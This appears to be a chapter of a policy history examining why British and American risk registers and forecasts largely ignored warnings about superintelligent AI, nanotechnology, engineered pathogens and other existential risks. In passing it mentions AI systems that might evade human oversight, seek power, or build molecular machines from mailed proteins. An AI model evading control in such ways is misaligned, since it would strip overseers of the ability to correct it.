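The Cabinet Office published the register in August 2008 as the public version of a confidential assessment that officials had been making since 2005. Tesh's unit first asked roughly 100 people across government which risks to include. The same people then agreed on how likely each risk was over five years and how much harm it would do, counting deaths, illness, economic damage, social disruption and public anxiety. Officials plotted the results on a chart of likelihood against impact. Each risk had a lead department responsible for preparing for it. Local councils, police forces and health services already had a legal duty to assess the risks in their areas, and used the national assessment as a guide.

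The 2008 chart included floods, severe weather, animal disease, industrial and transport accidents, and several kinds of terrorist attack, but not AI. Pandemic influenza had the highest impact rating. Engineered pathogens came under "non-conventional attacks", along with chemical and nuclear weapons.

Suppose one of Tesh's 100 colleagues had proposed superintelligent AI. The table compares how it would have fared with how influenza did.

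| Step | Pandemic influenza | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody in government proposes it | Health officials had planned for it for years | No department worked on it |
| Likelihood over five years | Three pandemics in the twentieth century suggest about 14 per cent | Close to zero, because no program in 2008 could begin to redesign itself |
| Impact | 50,000 to 750,000 deaths in Britain | Possibly everyone |
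| Lead department | Health | None |

The proposal fails at the second step, even if one accepts everything the people at Oxford believed, because almost everyone thought that most of the danger lay decades ahead and very little between 2008 and 2013. If the risk were spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, their median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction from AI would come to about 1 in 370 for any five-year period. That would have been high enough to include, since the lowest band of likelihood in the public editions of the early 2010s ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. (The Stern Review's assumed rate of extinction gives about 1 in 200.) With most of the risk decades away, officials who repeated the exercise every year would have kept getting an answer close to zero until AI capable of causing extinction was about five years away.

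Posner and Matheny would have multiplied the tiny probability by the enormous loss. The register's chart does not allow this, because its scale for harm has a top category. In the 2023 edition, that category starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills everybody in Britain. Such a scale is reasonable for an office that has to decide how many ambulances and flood barriers the country needs, but it does not distinguish extinction from a very bad flood.

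Officials considered biological attacks but left out the engineered pandemic that Bostrom and Rees feared, caused by a pathogen worse than anything in nature. They planned for each risk around a "reasonable worst case", a severe version of the event that they still thought plausible. Such a pathogen did not qualify, so the biological attack they listed was a much smaller risk.

### The reports of 2014 and 2017

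The British government next published a serious discussion of extinction in 2014, in the evidence for the annual report of its chief scientific adviser, by then Mark Walport. Two Oxford researchers, Beckstead and Ord (2014), wrote one of the twelve chapters. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk almost word for word.

Beckstead and Ord began by arguing that nature is unlikely to destroy us soon. Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be under 2 per cent, so the real risk is probably lower. They made the same argument with *Homo erectus*, which lasted 18,000 centuries. At a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, they put the chance of surviving that long at under 2 per cent, though it is nearer 3. Human technology has no such record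 of safety. President Kennedy later estimated that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ending in nuclear war had been between one in three and even.

Beckstead and Ord's main examples were engineered pathogens and AI. They cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 of whom replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050, and an 8 per cent chance that the long-term result would be an existential catastrophe. They warned against taking these numbers at face value, since few researchers had replied and people who build AI are not experts in forecasting its effects on society. But they also criticised the AAAI panel for dismissing public fears without giving reasons. Because researchers disagreed, they wrote, nobody could rule out a genuine risk, and the government should include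 long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning.

This modest request appeared in an official volume and came from outsiders whom the chief scientific adviser's office had invited to contribute. The volume carried a notice that the contributors' views were not government policy. The Ministry of Defence had used almost the same disclaimer for its doomsday paragraph in 2007.

The Finnish foreign ministry sponsored a longer report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, published in 2017. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh named it and the British chapter as notable early steps by governments. The Finnish report had three main recommendations: rules for research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), international exercises to prepare for severe engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in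 general. It discussed AI, but none of these recommendations was specifically about AI.

### How officials describe the risks now

Nine years later, the Government Office for Science did much of what Beckstead and Ord had asked for. Between April and September 2023, its staff consulted more than 50 experts on the most advanced AI systems and described several possible futures for AI up to 2030 for policymakers. The uncertainties in a later version, *AI Scenarios 2030*, include whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended". Every page of the full document carries a note that it is not a statement of government policy.

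AI entered the National Risk Register in August 2023, but as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem that officials do not score in the same way as a sudden emergency. They gave disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness as examples. For the January 2025 edition, they moved chronic risks to a separate analysis, which the government published that July. The register still includes biological dangers, among them a natural pandemic, an accidental release from a laboratory and a large attack. Officials now assess malicious acts over two years and other emergencies over five, so an attack with an engineered pathogen must seem plausible within two years, a shorter period than in 2008.

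American intelligence analysts used much stronger language for a time. *Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council published in March 2021, said that technology might increase the number of existential threats, and named runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. All four were on Bostrom's 2002 list. But the agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 treated AI mostly as a field in which China wanted to overtake the United States, and biological weapons as something hostile states might possess. That August, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the group that wrote the *Global Trends* series, and accused it of drafting the next edition to serve a political agenda.

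Congress had meanwhile addressed the short planning period with a law of December 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, published in 2024, and considered AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The Oxford workshop had recommended similar research for Britain sixteen years earlier.

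### Whether a listing led to money or rules

Pandemic influenza is the best evidence that the risk assessment could lead the government to prepare. The disease ranked near the top of the confidential assessment and then of the public register, and it had a lead department. Between 2006 and 2013 the British health department spent about £560 million on antiviral drugs for a pandemic. Fear of bird flu would probably have produced some of that spending anyway, but the assessment gave officials an estimate of deaths to plan for.

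The same officials prepared much less for other diseases. In the 2017 register, they expected an outbreak of a new infection other than influenza to kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in Britain, and the public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Listing a risk therefore helped to direct money towards the specific disaster that officials had described.

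The longer forecasts are harder to connect to any decision. In 2014 a defence minister, Andrew Murrison, said publicly that past editions of the Ministry of Defence series had informed Britain's national security strategy. That year, officials arranged for directors from across the government to hear from the forecasters, according to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning global strategic trends* (2014). The series continues, and its seventh edition, *Global Strategic Trends*, looks as far as 2055. But the 2007 edition covered more than 500 developments, and an official could use its forecasts of population or energy demand without reading the doomsday paragraph. There is no sign that this paragraph led to a budget, a rule or a follow-up study.

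The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. It added AI to its risk register only in August, and finished consulting its experts in September. The taskforce is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems. Officials had been able to read about superior machine intelligence in a Ministry of Defence report since 2007, but the government did not fund a response until there were products to test.

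The government has not followed up with binding rules. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a member quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the minister replied that the government would remain vigilant and that existing regulators would draw on the institute's findings. The government's update on AI that September listed no bill on the most advanced systems.

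## Why most of the warnings changed little

By the end of 2010, governments had taken several measures against engineered pathogens, most of them voluntary, and had done almost nothing about the other new dangers that Joy, Bostrom and Rees described. Some writers attribute this to how people judge rare events. Others blame the incentives of governments, divided expert advice or the poor reputation of the people who gave the warnings, and a few think that officials were right to wait.

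### Disasters that nobody remembers

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University who spoke at the Oxford conference in 2008, calls the problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a fishery or a forest each take too much and ruin it. Societies can often prevent this because the catch shrinks or the price of timber rises while there is still time to agree on limits. Wiener (2005), discussing Posner's book on catastrophe in *Book Reviews*, used the new phrase for sudden, extreme events that may give no such warning.

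Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gave three reasons why people neglect threats to human survival. They judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody can remember a human extinction. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. The law deters carelessness by making people pay afterwards, which does not work if the accident would also destroy the courts. Wiener thought the best argument for acting early was that nobody can learn from such a disaster by experience, and that uncertainty about the risk was a weaker argument.

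Yudkowsky made a similar case in "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks", another of his chapters in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book. He described a study that asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. An official who thought about human deaths in the same way would spend about as much to prevent a billion as to prevent ten million.

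But some of the biases on Yudkowsky's list make people overestimate a danger. In 1982, psychologists asked professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. Another group estimated the chance of a breakdown for any reason. The first group gave the higher estimate, although a breakdown after an invasion cannot be more likely than a breakdown for any reason. The extra detail made the story more convincing, although it made it less probable. Yudkowsky's own story of an AI that orders proteins by mail and builds molecular machines from them is open to the same objection. Wiener, too, acknowledged research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreadful dangers. At the Oxford conference, James Hughes gave a talk on the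 opposite errors of people who expect technology to bring either paradise or doom, according to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008).

Psychology can account for both neglect and panic, so it helps to ask officials what they do. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy for governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, an epidemiologist who had advised governments predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through personal contacts and spoke to them a decade after the main events in this history, so the interviews show how some officials think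 but cannot prove why earlier ones did so little.

### Who would pay to protect everyone

A country that prevents human extinction protects every other country too, including those that contributed nothing. Most of the people who benefit have not been born and cannot vote. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups provide too little of what all their members want, because each member hopes the others will contribute, and Bostrom applied this idea to existential risks in 2002. If this were the main obstacle, even the largest governments would do little and wait for others to act.

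Olson's prediction has often failed. Wiener mentioned the American Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A large country also has reason to act alone, because extinction would cost it so much. The United States had about 300 million people in 2008. At $7 million per life, which Wiener gave as the government's figure for health regulations, their deaths would cost about $2.1 quadrillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth $2.1 billion to living Americans, even if they cared nothing for foreigners or later generations. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* advises people who care about the far future to accept, in politics, a count of benefits limited to living citizens, and to ask governments for a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

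Olson's theory may explain why small countries left the subject to large ones, but not why the United States did so little about AI or molecular manufacturing, unless its officials also thought that the risk was close to zero or that no amount of spending would reduce it.

Lawmakers may have neglected some of the warnings simply because they lacked time. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees compared them to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of meetings in Britain between late 2024 and May 2025, supports this. She reports that a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices had time to study AI, although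 most of the staff she met wanted to learn more.

### Ridicule

Wiener opened his 2005 review with the cartoon figure of a bearded man with a sign saying the end is near. He hoped that Posner, a conservative judge, would help make disaster a respectable subject. Fifteen years later, the subject was still not entirely respectable. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees looked forward to a time when a general would not take someone working on existential risk for "a doomsday prepper". Another thought the term "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead.

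Ridicule cannot explain much, because people with excellent reputations, among them Rees and Kofi Annan, often got no further.

A recent campaign in Britain shows that people without a reputation can at least get a hearing from politicians. In September 2024, the non-profit ControlAI began asking members of Britain's legislatures to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. It started with no parliamentary contacts, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 first briefings, 126 for politicians and 14 for their staff alone. In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, Andrea Miotti claimed a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers.

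These are the organisation's own figures, and politicians who agree to meet it are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. ControlAI also began after ChatGPT had made AI a familiar topic. Even so, the campaign has produced debates and proposals but no law. In March 2026, members of several parties tabled an amendment to give ministers last-resort powers over data centres and AI models. One of them, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

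### Divided experts and interested agencies

Officials who cannot judge a technical argument themselves have to rely on experts. In the 2000s, Smalley told them that Drexler's assemblers were impossible, and most of the AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely. In 2009 the leading AI researchers were less worried than the outsiders who had raised the alarm. This does not fit Wiener's expectation that experts will worry about rare catastrophes more than the public does, though that expectation holds for asteroids.

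Whether experts support a warning depends partly on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI specialists, found that many of them knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least also worried least. The paper treats this as a gap in their education, but it could also mean that people who are already worried read the safety literature and others don't. In a much larger survey that the paper cites, roughly 40 per cent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than one in ten, so a government can still find eminent advisers on either side.

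The agencies that received warnings were often promoting the technology they were warned about. The American nanotechnology programme was supposed to consider the dangers of AI while it spent billions of dollars speeding up nanotechnology, and CERN wrote the safety report on its own collider. The US Atomic Energy Commission had likewise both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

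*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum 2014) recalls that in 1945 some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that its test might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small and wrote in their report that more work was highly desirable, but they went ahead with the test. Baum argued that such a decision should depend on how bad life would be without the technology as well as on the size of the risk. People who have spent years on a project are likely to overestimate its benefits.

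Still, agencies with a stake in a technology sometimes acted. The Department of Health and Human Services paid for much of American biology but created an advisory board on its misuse. The department's stake in research may help explain why it preferred voluntary guidance.

The belief that nobody can stop a technology has a similar effect. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often described the development of AI as unavoidable. An executive of the chip company NVIDIA told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. The study concluded that this belief directly affected how senators saw their role and led them to pass over problems they would otherwise have had to deal with. Kurzweil had made much the same argument about nanotechnology to the House Committee on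 Science in 2003. This argument is a reasonable objection to a total ban, but it does not show that safety tests or limits on particular uses are pointless.

### Warnings without a request

Good and Omohundro asked governments for nothing, and Yudkowsky asked mainly for research. This matters because officials prefer problems they can do something about. When Nathan and Hyams asked about distant threats, several interviewees soon turned to practical steps, especially ones that extended their organisations' existing work. A British research policy official moved from future technologies to the lessons of Covid-19 in a single answer. Some interviewees distrusted grand plans altogether because the agencies that would have to carry them out were rivals.

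Selman pointed out that the experiments that worried biologists in 1975 put people in the laboratory at immediate risk, so containment was an obvious precaution to ask for. In 2009, nobody could suggest an equivalent for a superintelligent program that did not exist.

If this is right, a warning should have more effect when it comes with a modest request to an agency that already does related work. But such a request may address only a small part of the danger, as DNA screening did.

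### The argument for waiting

The explanations so far assume that governments made a mistake. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that many of the warnings deserved less attention than they got. In *If and Then* (2007), he objected to arguments that begin "if this technology ever becomes possible" and end with something we supposedly have to do now, because along the way the speaker stops treating the technology as hypothetical. One of his examples was a central claim of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, that the world had to prepare for an age of abundance in case molecular manufacturing arrived within 20 to 50 years.

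Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously. He also objected to a paper in which Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that bias towards the status quo might explain much of the opposition to human enhancement. He thought this made doubters prove that they were not biased, when the people predicting a new technology should have had to produce evidence that it was coming. The same objection applies to explaining official inaction mainly by psychology.

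He contrasted this with global warming. Politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and had then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody was working out the ethics of living under water. He regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on remote possibilities while present technologies needed attention. *A Matter of Size* was close to what he wanted, because it concentrated on nanoparticles, which he considered a genuine problem.

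Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, answered him in *Explorative nanophilosophy*. Grunwald accepted that speculation about future technologies has a place if people make clear what knowledge it rests on and do not present it as applied ethics.

Nordmann has been right about nanofactories so far, but less so about brain implants. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer by concentrating, and by 2006 they could send 40. Nordmann criticised some workshop minutes that extrapolated from this to the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. These implants detected attempts to move the mouth and throat, so Nordmann could still argue that they did not read thoughts. Bostrom's sentence about 2050 also looks much more reasonable in 2026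 than Nordmann's objection to it.

Nordmann's advice to check the "if" first remains sensible. Christine Peterson had asked Congress to do the same in 2003, when she proposed a review of whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Following the advice requires paying for research on the question rather than ignoring it until the technology arrives.

The British scholar David Collingridge gave a more general reason for hesitation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. A legislator who tried to regulate advanced AI in 2005 would not have known that it would come from large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and might well have written rules for the wrong programs. By 2023, legislators knew what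 to regulate, but by then some of the world's richest companies depended on it.

Waiting is still risky under Collingridge's dilemma, because a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become easier to foresee. Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could easily correct, and to keep alternatives available. That advice is hard to apply to an accident that would kill everyone, since no one would be left to correct the mistake.

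Other objections concern priorities. Wiener noted that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers ever less likely ones, and that defending against one may cause another. A badly planned attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A paper from the Government of Canada (2023) recorded the view that most existential risks are too improbable or too far off to deserve much money, and the fear that neglecting present problems would weaken the institutions needed for later ones.

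Many specialists in AI policy still think this way. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked a panel of experts about European AI policy, and several worried more about nearer harms than about extinction. Asked about dangers to democratic societies, 55 per cent chose the concentration of power, 46 per cent disinformation and 41 per cent discrimination by algorithms. The question's wording steered them towards politics, so the percentages do not show how they would have ranked extinction.

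### Objections to the warners' methods

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised existential risk studies from within the field. They thought extinction deserved serious study, but that the dominant "techno-utopian approach", as they called it, had tied that study to the beliefs of a small group. This approach combines longtermism with the transhumanism and utilitarian ethics of the field's founders.

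Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers judged actions mainly by their consequences, and only some of those are utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

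Cremer and Kemp also objected that the field tended to look at threats one at a time, treated technological progress as inevitable, and relied too much on multiplying small probabilities by enormous values. They feared its advice could do more harm than good, for example by justifying dangerous emergency measures. They wanted to separate the study of extinction from ideas about the ideal society, and to let the public help decide which risks to accept.

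Not all of the warnings depended on Bostrom's definition, which an official in 2005 might have had trouble endorsing in full. Posner was not a transhumanist, Fink was worried about terrorists, and the German woman who sued over the collider feared for her life. Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field's influence has grown quickly, which would be surprising if its unusual values had kept governments away.

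### A test for telling good warnings from bad ones

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, tried to find out how officials could recognise a warning worth following. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy, another former White House official, studied people who had foreseen disasters such as the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud.

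Their four-part test covers the warning, the officials who must decide, the person giving the warning and the critics. They thought a warning deserved attention if it came from a proven expert who worked from data and felt personally responsible for acting on it. They were suspicious of critics who had a stake in the outcome or dismissed the claim without evidence. They also noted that officials find it hard to believe in something that has never happened.

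The warnings about synthetic DNA do well on this test, because Wimmer had made a virus and Church was one of the world's leading geneticists. The collider warning does badly, since its main advocates were not specialists in the relevant physics and CERN, despite its obvious stake, answered them in detail. The AI warning is harder to judge. Yudkowsky had no formal qualifications and little data, but the AAAI panel had published no reasons for its confidence. Clarke and Eddy included Yudkowsky among the living people whose warnings deserved a closer look, along with Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, who warned about gene editing.

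The test's main weakness is that they built it from warnings that had come true. To find out whether it works, someone would also have to apply it to false alarms, many of which probably came from stubborn experts with careless critics. Officials would have to put up with some false alarms in any case. The biologist Jared Diamond, whose book Wiener reviewed together with Posner's, argued that a warning system that never gives a false alarm must miss some real dangers.

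### The five cases compared

Warnings about human genetic modification had more effect in Europe than in the United States. Most scientists agreed that reproductive cloning and germline modification were too dangerous to attempt at the time, but they disagreed about whether to ban them permanently, as the Center for Genetics and Society wanted. Congress could not agree on a cloning ban, partly because many members would accept only one that also covered cloning for research. Much of Europe had already prohibited germline modification, and Britain tightened its law in 2008. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that involve modified embryos.

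| Case | Recent harm | Expert agreement that the danger was real | Existing agency | Concrete request | Official result by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (superintelligence) | None | No, most leading researchers were sceptical | None | Research, but hardly any rules | A clause in a law and a paragraph in a defence forecast |
| Nanotechnology (molecular manufacturing) | None | No, experts disagreed on whether it was possible | None for self-replicating machines | A technical review and a ban on free-living replicators | A study that did not assess the danger |
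| Human modification (germline) | None | Partly, on safety but not on a permanent ban | The FDA, and a licensing authority in Britain | A legal ban | No federal ban in the United States, but bans in much of Europe |
| Engineered pathogens | Five deaths in 2001, from a natural strain | Yes, on the possibility of misuse | The health department, the FBI and others | Screening of DNA orders and review of experiments | An advisory board and voluntary guidance |
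| Particle collider | None | No, nearly all physicists thought it safe | CERN and its member states | A halt, or a limit on energy | Courts refused every request |

Only the warnings about pathogens have something in every column of the table, and they had the most effect in the United States. A concrete request was not enough, because the collider's opponents made the most precise one. An existing agency was not enough either. The table cannot show whether recent harm or expert agreement mattered more, because only the pathogen case had both in full.

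Some governments acted without a recent disaster to prompt them. European countries banned germline modification before anyone had been born with an edited genome. The United States paid for most of the search for asteroids, though none had killed anyone in living memory. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. According to the Oxford conference's abstracts, David Morrison told the conference that the search had already catalogued more than 80 per cent of the most dangerous ones, though no global organisation was responsible for planning how to stop one.

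Governments can act on a warning even when there have been no recent deaths. Astronomers agreed on the need to search for dangerous asteroids, the work was inexpensive and suited NASA, and in 1994 people had watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. Wimmer's poliovirus may have had an effect similar to that of the comet, by showing the danger of synthetic DNA before anyone used it as a weapon.

The asteroid search fits Olson's theory poorly, because one country provided most of a benefit that everyone shared. It also shows that people can pay attention to an extremely rare disaster, so Wiener's explanation needs some adjustment. That explanation works best for dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate or measure, such as superintelligence in 2005. Ridicule and official self-interest probably made matters worse, but neither explains why some warnings succeeded and others did not. The explanation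 that best fits the record is that warnings succeeded when experts agreed the danger was real and an agency could carry out a specific, affordable request.

Later events in Britain are roughly consistent with this. The government paid for tests of advanced systems after more AI researchers became worried, but it has made no binding rules while experts remain divided.

This comparison covers only five cases, and their outcomes were known when they were chosen. With one clear success and five or six possible causes, several explanations fit. The entries also involve judgement. For example, if only harm from an *engineered* pathogen counted, the entry in that row would be "none" as well.

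No one can know what would have happened without the warnings. At least one DNA supplier started screening orders soon after the anthrax letters, and others might have followed without warnings from Church or the National Research Council. A warning that changes nothing has also failed only if it was correct. The courts had good reason not to stop the collider, and nobody yet knows whether governments were wrong about superintelligence.

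### Influence by other routes

A table of official results leaves out anything the warnings achieved through research, money or careers. Small changes to a law can also matter. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees persuaded a senior aide in Congress to change a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk as a result, although the member of Congress did not care much about the subject. The words about AI in the 2003 nanotechnology law may have had a similar origin, but they had no comparable effect on spending.

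The field has since grown. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn has credited Yudkowsky's writing with drawing him into the subject. Cremer and Kemp wrote that donors had given institutions in the field hundreds of millions of dollars, and that its ideas had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General and reached the British government through a think tank.

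*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds the British summit on AI safety in 2023, a fund of more than $600 million at the Future of Life Institute, and an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. These are examples of influence that the paper considers greater than the arguments justify. It challenges recent arguments, descended from Omohundro's, that AI systems will seek power, and notes that the theory of an intelligence explosion has also met objections.

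Careers provide some of the clearest evidence. Jason Matheny, who had worked out the $2.50 price for a year of life, became director of the US intelligence agencies' research office in 2015. He then founded a centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, worked in the White House and became president of RAND in 2022. RAND then carried out the risk assessment that Congress ordered that December. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* described the assessment as the first of its kind in the world. Matheny's career shows how someone from that small circle could later be in a position to help with such an assessment, though it does not prove that his 2007 paper led Congress to order it.

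The warnings may have had their largest effect on the companies that build AI. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a fierce critic of his company, and such recollections are weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Cheaper computing and the success of deep learning would probably have attracted investors anyway. But if Altman was even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings did more to speed up AI than to persuade any government to control it.
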